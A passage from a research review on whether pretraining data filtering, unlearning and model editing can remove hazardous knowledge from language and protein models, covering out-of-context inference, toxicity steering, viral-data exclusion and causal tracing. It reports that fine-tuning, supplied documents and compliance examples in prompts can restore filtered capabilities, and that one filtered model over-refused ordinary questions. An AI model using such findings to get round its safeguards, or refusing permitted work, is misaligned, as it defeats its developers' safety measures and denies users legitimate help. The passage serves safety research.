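In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact from hints scattered over many training documents. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and a city with a code name, such as "City 50337". One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, which places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. Distances from other cities narrow the location to Paris. No training example identified City 50337 as Paris, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't simply name a neighbour.

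The researchers trained the model on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. When asked which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions that depended on identifying the city, such as which food is common there. The test prompts contained no distances and the model could not write out its reasoning, so it had probably identified the city during training.

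The other tasks used coins, functions and hidden numbers:

| What the training examples showed | What the model had to infer | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from an unnamed city | Which city it was | Right name 56% of the time |
| Single flips of a biased coin | Whether it landed heads 70% or 80% of the time | Low accuracy, but the researchers could tell the coins apart from the model's probabilities in 22 of 24 cases |
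| Inputs and outputs of an unnamed function | The formula | Right for most simple functions, unreliable for more complicated ones |
| Outputs from two functions, without names | Which two functions they were | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | The value of each hidden number | 80% average probability on the right value |

Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, in which one coin would give about 85 heads and the other about 98. The evidence is spread so thinly across the flips that no single one is enough to identify the coin, and a filter that inspected them one at a time would find nothing to remove.

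GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. The researchers still judged that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences about dangerous subjects, which would require much more complex reasoning. Both models are now several generations old, so that judgement is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The training sets were also artificial, since every example bore on one of the hidden facts. In pretraining text, the relevant hints would be mixed with a vast amount of irrelevant material, although the researchers note that the greater variety of pretraining text could also help models make the inferences.

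A later study, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), suggests why the inference works. The researchers repeated the city and function tasks with Google's Gemma 3 12B and added a task in which the model learned always to choose the safer of two options, though neither option was labelled as safer. The model could afterwards describe itself as cautious. The researchers found that fine-tuning a single layer had roughly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. For the cautious model, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several other languages.

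They hypothesise that the model already represents the concept and that training only has to teach it which concept the hints refer to. GPT-3.5 had read a great deal about Paris, so it needed to learn only that City 50337 was Paris. A model that had never read about a particular laboratory finding would have no such concept to draw on. If the hypothesis is right, the city experiment makes inference from hints look like a bigger threat to data filtering than it is.

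But the explanation is incomplete. Repeated runs on the same function produced quite different steering vectors, and the vectors for cities and functions had no obvious meaning. The missing fact could also be a new combination of familiar things. GPT-3.5 inferred functions such as x + 883, which probably appeared in few training documents, presumably because it could already add. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) likewise reports that models use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about examples given to them later.

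*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence on hazardous proxies, though it is indirect. The filtered models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of other text, including general biology, which presumably contained many hints about the missing facts, but they scored around chance on the cloze questions. Inference from the remaining text evidently restored little of the missing knowledge that this difficult test could detect, at least in models of that size. No published experiment seems to have checked whether much larger models would infer more.

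### Answering from a supplied document

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone puts that fact in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers that accompany WMDP. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each abstract, with instructions to make it hard for a non-expert who hadn't read the abstract and trivial for one who had. The filtered models then answered the questions with and without the abstracts.

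The filtered models did well when the abstracts were in the prompt. Filtering had removed facts about the subject, but the models could still read a technical passage, find the relevant sentence and match it to one of four answers. They could have learned this skill from text on almost any subject, so a filter for hazardous biology would not remove it.

This failure is less serious than it may appear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that when a search tool can find the information for the model, a person can use the same tool, so the model adds little. The test's questions, for example, were meant to be trivial for anyone holding the abstract. The test shows that filtered models can look up an answer, but not that they can explain a difficult paper to a beginner or combine several papers into a plan. A model that could do those things would help someone who already had the documents. No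 published test seems to have measured how well filtered models do them.

The result may also depend on the kind of filtering. *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents but left plenty of biology in the training data, whereas token filtering hides a subject's vocabulary wherever it appears. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models repeated medical terms from a question but almost always misused them. One model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". A model this confused about basic terms would probably get less out of a supplied document, but Rathi and Radford did not run an open-book test.

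Unlearning can partly make up for this weakness. *Deep Ignorance* applied circuit breaking to its models, which then could no longer answer reliably even with the abstract in the prompt. None of the combinations of defences it tested worked when the model was both fine-tuned on the subject and given the abstract.

A filtered model's remaining ability to read sensitive papers could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could give trusted researchers access to a database of these papers and withhold it from everyone else. The same filtered model could then serve both groups.

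### Toxic text and the tendency to comply

The results so far concern facts, and filtering has worked much less well on tendencies. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), then trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. They gave all the models the same training to refuse harmful requests, and all of them then refused nearly every such request. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, which undid much of the safety training. Harmless fine-tuning is known to have this effect.

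The model trained on unfiltered text now complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model trained only on text with a score of 0. Maini and colleagues attribute the difference to lack of exposure, arguing that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe content if its training data contains none. But the gap is only five points, and keeping only the safest text also removed much ordinary material on sensitive subjects, so other differences in the text could have contributed.

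Adding text made a larger difference than removing it. Compliance fell to 33.6% when the researchers added mildly unsafe passages rewritten with explanations and context. It fell to 25.1% when they also added dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and to 20.0% with essays on why such requests are wrong. This approach would not suit hazardous biology, because the rewriting deliberately preserves the facts, including the details of any dangerous procedure.

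Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added different amounts of text from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, ranging from 0% to 25% of the total. Because the clean text stayed the same, any difference between versions had to come from the 4chan posts or from chance. They trained each version twice to limit the role of chance.

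They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the direction that represents toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people.

| Pretraining text | No intervention | Polite instruction in the prompt | Training on preferred answers | Weak steering | Strong steering |
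|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 32.1 | 38.9 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 29.1 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every intervention. Strong steering roughly halved the probability that it typically assigned to the correct next word in ordinary text. Weak steering hardly affected its predictions, yet still left it less toxic on this test than the clean model with strong steering. Once 4chan text exceeded about 10% of the training data, adding more made the steered models more toxic again.

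Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how the network stores concepts. A model has fewer dimensions in its activations than concepts to represent, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones. In a tiny artificial network, they found that patterns more common in the training data overlapped less with others. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity most accurately in the activations of the Olmo model trained with the most 4chan text. If toxicity has its own direction, steering can suppress it without disturbing much else. In this case, more text on the unwanted subject made the model's representation of it more localised.

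### Why knowledge and tendencies might differ

These findings seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where removing text created a durable safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues propose that both are right because *Deep Ignorance* concerns precise knowledge and these findings concern tendencies. Precise knowledge, such as a scientific fact, comes from a small share of the documents, so a filter can remove its source. A tendency such as toxicity or compliance doesn't require precise knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text. They suggest that a model might need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it, but only in the case of tendencies.

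They tested part of this on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on ordinary text and one on text filtered to remove harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was considerably easier to manipulate with prompts that contained examples of compliance. This fits the hypothesis, but the test covered one pair of small models and measured only tendencies. The evidence about knowledge comes from different models, filters and tests.

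The toxicity scores also give some support to the idea that tendencies have broad sources. Without any intervention, the model trained only on clean text scored 41.4, compared with 49.5 for the model whose training data included 4chan. Most of the toxicity that ToxiGen measures must therefore have come from sources other than 4chan. Some may have come from toxic pages left in the clean text, and some from the model's general tendency to continue a passage in the same tone.

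Compliance with harmful requests is an even clearer example of what document removal leaves behind. A model that has learned to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too unless something teaches it not to. Removing harmful documents doesn't teach the model to refuse and can't remove its general ability to follow instructions.

The contrast is less clear in fine-tuning, where a tendency can also come from a small, narrow dataset, such as the insecure code in Kowal and colleagues' tests. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions another example, in which a model trained to answer with 19th-century bird names began to act as though it were living in the 19th century.

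The steering-vector results suggest a way to reconcile these findings. A pretrained model can already imitate cautious people, cruel people and Victorians, and a little fine-tuning may only select one of these characters. If so, removing the fine-tuning examples prevents that selection, but removing toxic documents from pretraining leaves a model that can still be made toxic in many other ways. A missing fact is different because the model has to learn it from somewhere. This is only an interpretation, and no published experiment has compared removing a fact with removing a tendency from the same pretraining data.

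Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment partly tests whether removing knowledge also makes a model harder to control. Refusal training worked after token removal, which supports O'Brien and colleagues' view that the problem is specific to tendencies. The result held on average over three repetitions and was similar when the models answered with a single refusal marker instead of a sentence.

Rathi and Radford argue that toxicity is different because its vocabulary doesn't become unfamiliar the way medical terms do. Training data without toxic text still contains nearly all the words in an insult, because people also use them harmlessly, so the model has to distinguish insults by how the words are used.

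But refusal training worked badly after document filtering, the approach *Deep Ignorance* took. Depending on how the filter works, removing knowledge can therefore make refusals harder to teach. The simple division between knowledge and tendencies doesn't predict this. The practical harm may be limited when the model has little dangerous knowledge to give away, but the filtered model also often refused ordinary questions, which made it less useful.

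### Where cybersecurity falls

Hacking requires both specific facts and general skill. A filter could probably remove many of the facts, such as which version of a program contains a known flaw, by removing the documents that state them. But finding a new flaw means reading code closely and noticing what its author overlooked, which is also how programmers fix ordinary bugs. If a model learns this skill mainly from general programming text, as the shared documents behind arithmetic suggest, removing security text would leave much of the skill intact.

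None of the published filtering experiments discussed so far tested this directly. They removed biology, medicine or information about weapons of mass destruction. Some experiments on removable parts of a network use cybersecurity text, but they separate the knowledge in a different way.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview provides suggestive evidence. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and its skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, disputes this kind of explanation and suggests that the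 improvement probably came from serious, deliberate reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

Even if the article is right, it concerns the tasks the model was trained on, not the documents in its training data. If that data covered much of the web, it presumably included many descriptions of security flaws. Training on coding tasks may have taught the model to use that information, in which case removing the descriptions beforehand could still have made a difference.

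*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) tested the effect of adding written knowledge rather than removing it. An AI agent attempted 15 hacking challenges, three times each under each condition, with or without written security procedures in its prompt. It succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts without them and in 39 of 45 with the fullest set. The difference could easily be chance, as its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 25. The agent evidently didn't need the procedures in its prompt for most of the challenges. But it may have learned similar ones in pretraining, so its success doesn't show that a model could succeed without ever learning them.

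Anthropic dealt with the risk in its later Claude Fable 5 by restricting access to the model's cybersecurity skill. Classifiers screen for cybersecurity requests and pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5, which lacks this restriction, scores far higher. The skill is still in the system, so blocking access to it depends on the classifiers. Anthropic's choice doesn't prove that filtering the training data would have failed, since a company may want to sell the same skill to defenders. Measuring how much filtering could achieve would require training models with and without security text, then comparing them on practical hacking tasks as well as factual questions. No such comparison seems to have been published.

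## Removing viral data from protein models

Protein sequences are much easier to sort than writing about computer security. Public databases record which organism a sequence came from, so developers can remove the viral ones without training a classifier to identify them. Models trained on these databases therefore show what filtering can achieve when label errors are a smaller problem. They are also a safety concern, because they could help someone design a dangerous virus and developers often publish the weights.

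### What a protein model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. To train the widely used ESM-2 models, a program picks 15% of the letters in a sequence and hides most of them. For each picked position, the model uses the letters on both sides to assign a probability to every possible letter.

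Related proteins in different species descend from a common ancestor. Some positions in their amino acid chains have stayed almost unchanged during evolution, while others have varied. According to *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models*, ESM models learn these patterns of mutation and conservation within protein families. A model trained on many species' versions of haemoglobin can learn which positions tolerate a change, even though nothing in its training data explains what haemoglobin does.

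The same probabilities can predict the effect of a mutation. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025), in *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference*, give the usual score for replacing one amino acid with another:

score = log P(new amino acid) − log P(original amino acid)

If a model gives the original amino acid a 40% chance at that position and the replacement 2%, the score is about −3, which suggests the mutation is harmful. Researchers rank many mutations of a protein by this score and compare the ranking with laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

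Gordon and colleagues also used influence functions to find the training sequences that raised the probability that an ESM-2 model assigned to four well-known proteins. Sequences related to the protein had the most influence, and an ordinary search for similar sequences found some of the most influential ones. In language models, by contrast, word searches and influence scores often picked out different passages. Four proteins are a small sample, but the result suggests that a model learns about a protein largely from related sequences.

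### Models released without viral data

Developers have already used this kind of filtering on published models. ESM3-open, a protein design model, learned from 2.78 billion natural proteins. Its developers removed virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. This made the model considerably worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

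Evo 2, which has up to 40 billion weights, is trained on DNA instead of protein sequences. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 2 predicted the excluded kind of genome poorly, and its scores did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from viruses that infect humans.

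One would expect this if the exclusion had worked. But there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, and viral sequences may be hard to predict anyway. Maiwald and colleagues trained an unfiltered model with 650 million weights, and even that model had a higher loss on viral proteins than on others.

### Four nested exclusions

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published a matched comparison. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and trained each size on a full collection of about 50 million sequences and on versions with viral material removed. There were four exclusions, each containing everything in the one before it:

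| What the researchers removed | Sequences removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and other sequences that closely resemble theirs | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The last row shows the limits of sorting by organism. Bacterial genomes, for example, often contain DNA that viruses inserted long ago, and a database may list the resulting proteins under the bacterium. Also removing proteins that resemble viral ones made the excluded set more than five times as large.

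The next table compares models trained without any viral data (the third exclusion) with unfiltered models of the same size. The researchers measured the models' loss on 5,161 viral sequences kept out of training, and tested their predictions of mutation effects against laboratory data on 31 sets of mutations in viral proteins.

| Weights | Rise in loss on viral proteins | Change in correlation for viral mutations |
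|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 means the probability the model typically gave to the right amino acid fell by about 16%. The first three changes in correlation are small enough to be due to chance. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any size.

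The gap grew because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between 8 million and 3 billion weights, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, or about 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the filtered model gained 99% as much as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered language models also widens with size for medicine. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same for several other subjects.

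Most of what a larger model gains on viral proteins therefore depends on viral data, but some of it comes from elsewhere. One likely source is chemistry that all proteins share. In the two largest models, filtering worsened predictions of a mutated viral protein's stability less than predictions of how well it would function. Stability presumably depends more on general physical rules, which a model can learn from any protein.

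Only the larger models also learned about viral proteins from non-viral lookalikes. Removing the lookalikes along with the viruses made almost no difference to models with 8 million and 35 million weights. At 3 billion, it raised the loss on viral proteins by a further 0.086, about half as much again as removing the viruses alone. Grosse and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, where larger models drew on passages that looked less like the question. Larger models may therefore need a wider filter than smaller ones.

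### How uneven the effect was

The nested exclusions show how the effect changes as a filter removes less data. Nobody has tested this with hazardous text. In models with 650 million weights, removing only the viral families that infect humans raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. The widest exclusion removed 42 times as many sequences and raised the loss by 0.161. Removing about a thousandth of the collection therefore produced 63% of the largest effect the researchers measured at that size.

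Removing only some virus families from the training data left the model about as good at predicting most of the others. This suggests that knowledge of a viral family is localised in that family's own sequences rather than across viral data as a whole. A developer who excludes only certain viruses should therefore expect little effect on the rest.

Removing every virus from the training data affected some viral families far more than others. In the model with 3 billion weights, one family accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. That family was in all four exclusions, which helps to explain why the narrowest exclusion had such a large effect. The researchers could be confident of a decline in predicting mutation effects for only one family, partly because they had very few laboratory datasets for most of the others.

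The differences in loss between families are more likely to reflect how much the unfiltered models had learned about each family than how the sequences were labelled. The filter removed every sequence that the database listed as viral. The unfiltered models were best at predicting the family that lost the most, and in the two largest sizes, families that the unfiltered model predicted well generally lost more than those it predicted badly. A family with almost no loss may therefore be one that the unfiltered model had learned little about.

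This would be less reassuring if better models learned those families from other data. Maiwald and colleagues trained their models for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when they stopped. They expect longer training to increase the average effect of filtering, but the average poorly predicts the effect on any one virus.

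Larger models may not continue the trend either. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that protein models get worse at predicting mutation effects beyond a certain size. If the unfiltered model stops improving on this test, the gap between it and the filtered model could stop growing even though the filter works as well as before. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

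All of these tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, which is a proxy for the risk that someone could do harm. No benchmark yet shows how much that risk changes when loss or correlation changes.

### Whether the capability stays absent

Filtering can show that a capability depends on certain data, but someone who has both that data and the model's weights can train the capability back in. Further training on the excluded data restored the filtered models' performance with modest resources, though larger models needed more. The models were learning from sequences they had missed, so their recovery is not evidence that the knowledge was already in the weights.

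How the cost changes with size is a point on which two studies seem to disagree. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training to recover, as a share of their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more. Both calculated something like this:

recovery share = tokens needed for recovery / tokens used in pretraining

Much of the disagreement comes from the denominator of the recovery share, which is the amount of pretraining. In Rathi and Radford's study, a model with ten times as many weights had about ten times as much pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. Suppose that a model with ten times as many weights needs twice as many tokens to recover. Its recovery share would be a fifth of the smaller model's under the first design and twice the smaller model's under the second, even though the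 models behaved the same way in both.

Glarou and Jaggi's medical models, which were also pretrained on text in proportion to their size, fit this explanation. Between 113 million and 1 billion weights, the amount of medical text that the document-filtered models needed for recovery fell slightly, while the amount of pretraining text grew about ninefold. The ratio of recovery text to pretraining text therefore fell to about a twelfth of what it was at 113 million weights.

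But the fraction doesn't explain everything, because the number of recovery tokens stayed roughly flat in those medical models and rose in the protein models. (The rise is clear only up to 650 million weights. Between there and 3 billion, the computation needed to recover on one group of viral sequences grew by a factor of three to six, while the computation per token grew by a factor of about four, so the number of tokens could have gone either way.)

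Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens to recover, since they learn more from each example. The larger models did improve faster, but they also had a larger gap to close. When the researchers removed all viruses, the gap in loss was nearly 30 times as large at 3 billion weights as at 8 million. In Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models, the gap on medical questions was about the same at every size. The number of tokens needed may therefore depend mainly on how much the filtering took away, but protein sequences and medical articles differ in so many other ways that two studies aren't enough to be sure.

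A safeguard should probably be judged by the absolute cost of recovering the capability, rather than by that cost as a share of pretraining, because whoever retrains a published model doesn't pay for its pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of recovery could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger protein models. For models of the sizes they tested, they conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also have to control who can get the weights or the excluded data.

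## Finding knowledge in a trained model's weights

Training the same model with and without certain data shows whether a capability depends on that data, but not where in the trained model the capability is stored. A developer who has already trained a model on hazardous text and can't afford to retrain it needs to know which weights to change. Skipping whole layers of medical models narrowed the location only to about half of the network. Other researchers have looked for single facts, such as the city where a building stands, because a fact has one right answer and the probability a model gives that answer is easy to measure.

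### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, causal tracing. It runs a model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, a program records the model's activations at every token and every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
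3. In the restoration run, the program adds the same noise but puts back the clean activations at one token and one layer. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

The effect of the restored state is

effect = P(right answer, restored) − P(right answer, corrupted)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 90% in the clean run, 1% in the corrupted run and 40% in a third run with one state restored. Restoring that state recovers 39 of the 89 percentage points lost. Repeating the third run with the state at each token and layer restored in turn shows which states matter most.

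Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there.

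On the last token of the name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues then repeated the test while holding the MLP blocks at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers now had little effect, so those states had mattered mainly because later MLP blocks used them. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers add facts about a subject when they process its name, and that attention heads in higher layers copy the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

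But causal tracing changes activations, not weights, and a layer's activations include what all the earlier layers have added. To test whether the middle MLP blocks store facts, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite a fact in those blocks' weights.

### Rewriting a single fact

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats part of an MLP block as a memory. This part is a table of weights, W. When the model reads a subject's name, a list of numbers called the key enters the table, and another list, the value, comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works out the building's usual key, k, and searches for a value, v, that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the table to

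W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C records how keys vary together in ordinary text. Given the key k, the new table returns v, because the terms involving C cancel and leave Wk + (v − Wk). For another subject's key, k′, the output shifts by (v − Wk) multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. That fraction is close to zero if the two keys have little in common, so changing the Space Needle's location in the model should hardly affect its answers about London Bridge.

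The researchers tested ROME on 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the false statements changed the answers just as reliably but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

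This was the strongest early evidence that facts are localised, but a single MLP block is large. The weight matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL contains about 10 million weights, and an edit can change all of them slightly. The edits also work in only one direction. Editing the Space Needle's location doesn't change which landmark the model associates with Seattle, so rewriting the fact completely takes two edits. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that a training sentence hardly influences the model's answers to questions that put the same fact in the opposite order.

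### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had already reported that facts depend on a handful of MLP units, often called neurons. They studied BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words and has about 37,000 such units. Their method raises one unit's activation from zero to its normal level in small steps and adds up how much this increases the probability of the right answer. It then keeps only the units that score highly for most wordings of a fact, to exclude those that respond to a particular phrase.

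The researchers found an average of 4.1 units per fact. Facts of different kinds, such as a capital city and a birthplace, shared almost no units. Switching off a fact's units lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Switching off units chosen only because they were highly active lowered the probability by 1.5%.

Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average number of units was between two and five, so the small number is limited evidence that the knowledge is localised. Switching these units off left about 71% of the original probability, so the model must have drawn on other parts too. The method also worked poorly for editing. When Meng and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% in the unedited model.

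Dai and colleagues found most of the units in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues placed facts in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The models and methods differed, but Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, took the disagreement as a sign that layers may be the wrong way to describe where such information is. They also used the knowledge-neuron method to look for grammar, and it worked as well as it did for facts. In BERT, "this" and "that" shared one important unit, and "these" and "those" shared another. Switching these units off changed the words' probabilities but had little effect on which word the model preferred.

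Niu and colleagues then gave ROME two harder tests. An edit to a fact about toothache should also apply to "tooth pain", and a model edited to name Rome as the capital of Canada should also give Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. ROME did badly on both. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP weights store patterns of expression rather than knowledge. The failure with synonyms matters for removing a dangerous capability, even if the question of what counts as knowledge may not, because an edit hasn't removed a fact if the model still gives the old answer when someone uses a synonym.

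### Why tracing is a poor guide to editing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing didn't show where to edit each fact, which limits its usefulness for removal. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. Many facts had their strongest effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually make edits. Edits within layers 4 to 9 still worked on those facts.

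The researchers edited each fact at nine different layers and measured how far the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. The strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer was a poor guide to how well an edit there worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

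These percentages partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME achieved 99% of the possible rise at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing the right answer without supplying a new one. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The results were nearly identical for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. They also held for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, and another method of locating facts.

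Meng and colleagues reported a strong match between tracing and editing, but they compared averages over many facts. On average, middle layers can show strong tracing effects and be good places to edit, even if the tracing result for a particular fact doesn't help predict the best layer for editing that fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute. The final answer depends on the total from all the layers. If five layers together add 10 points for "Seattle", an edit to another layer that adds 20 points for "Paris" changes the answer, even though the five layers' contributions are still there. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

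A part of the network can therefore carry a fact even though editing other parts can also change the answer, and the original fact may survive a successful edit. Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where the model carries information as it computes an answer. They acknowledge that they studied only short factual prompts, and that larger models or other kinds of knowledge could give different results.

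Similar doubts apply to methods that try to remove knowledge by first locating it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes an experiment in which changing random regions of a model worked as well as changing the regions that supposedly held the knowledge.

### Editing the lookup instead of the answer

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) agrees that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing but argues that better ways of locating facts can help. It distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. When a model processes an athlete's name, MLP blocks in the early layers add information about the athlete's sport. Later parts extract that information and use it to produce a word. Methods that measure only the effect on the output, such as causal tracing, tend to select the later parts. Editing those parts can block one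 route to the answer but leave the fact available through other routes.

They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using a set of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations. The classifiers became much more accurate between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so the researchers edited the MLP blocks in those layers.

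In one experiment, researchers trained the models to stop associating basketball players with basketball, changing only selected parts of the network. The table shows how often the models still named the right sport in the original question format and in a multiple-choice format.

| Parts that training could change | Right sport, original format | Right sport, multiple choice | MMLU, a general exam |
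|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Parts chosen by attribution patching, a faster approximation of tracing | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| The whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching removed the right answer completely in the original format, but the model still chose it 77% of the time in multiple-choice questions. Editing the lookup layers worked in both formats. Editing the whole model worked nearly as well, with a small loss in general performance, so much of the gap in the table comes from the two tracing methods' poor results. The multiple-choice questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Scores below that don't prove the knowledge is gone, because a model can get them by avoiding the word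 "basketball".

Lookup editing had a clearer advantage when the researchers reassigned 16 or 64 individual athletes to another sport. In multiple-choice questions, it produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than editing guided by causal tracing or editing the whole model. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the original facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. Simple classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing, with almost 100% accuracy.

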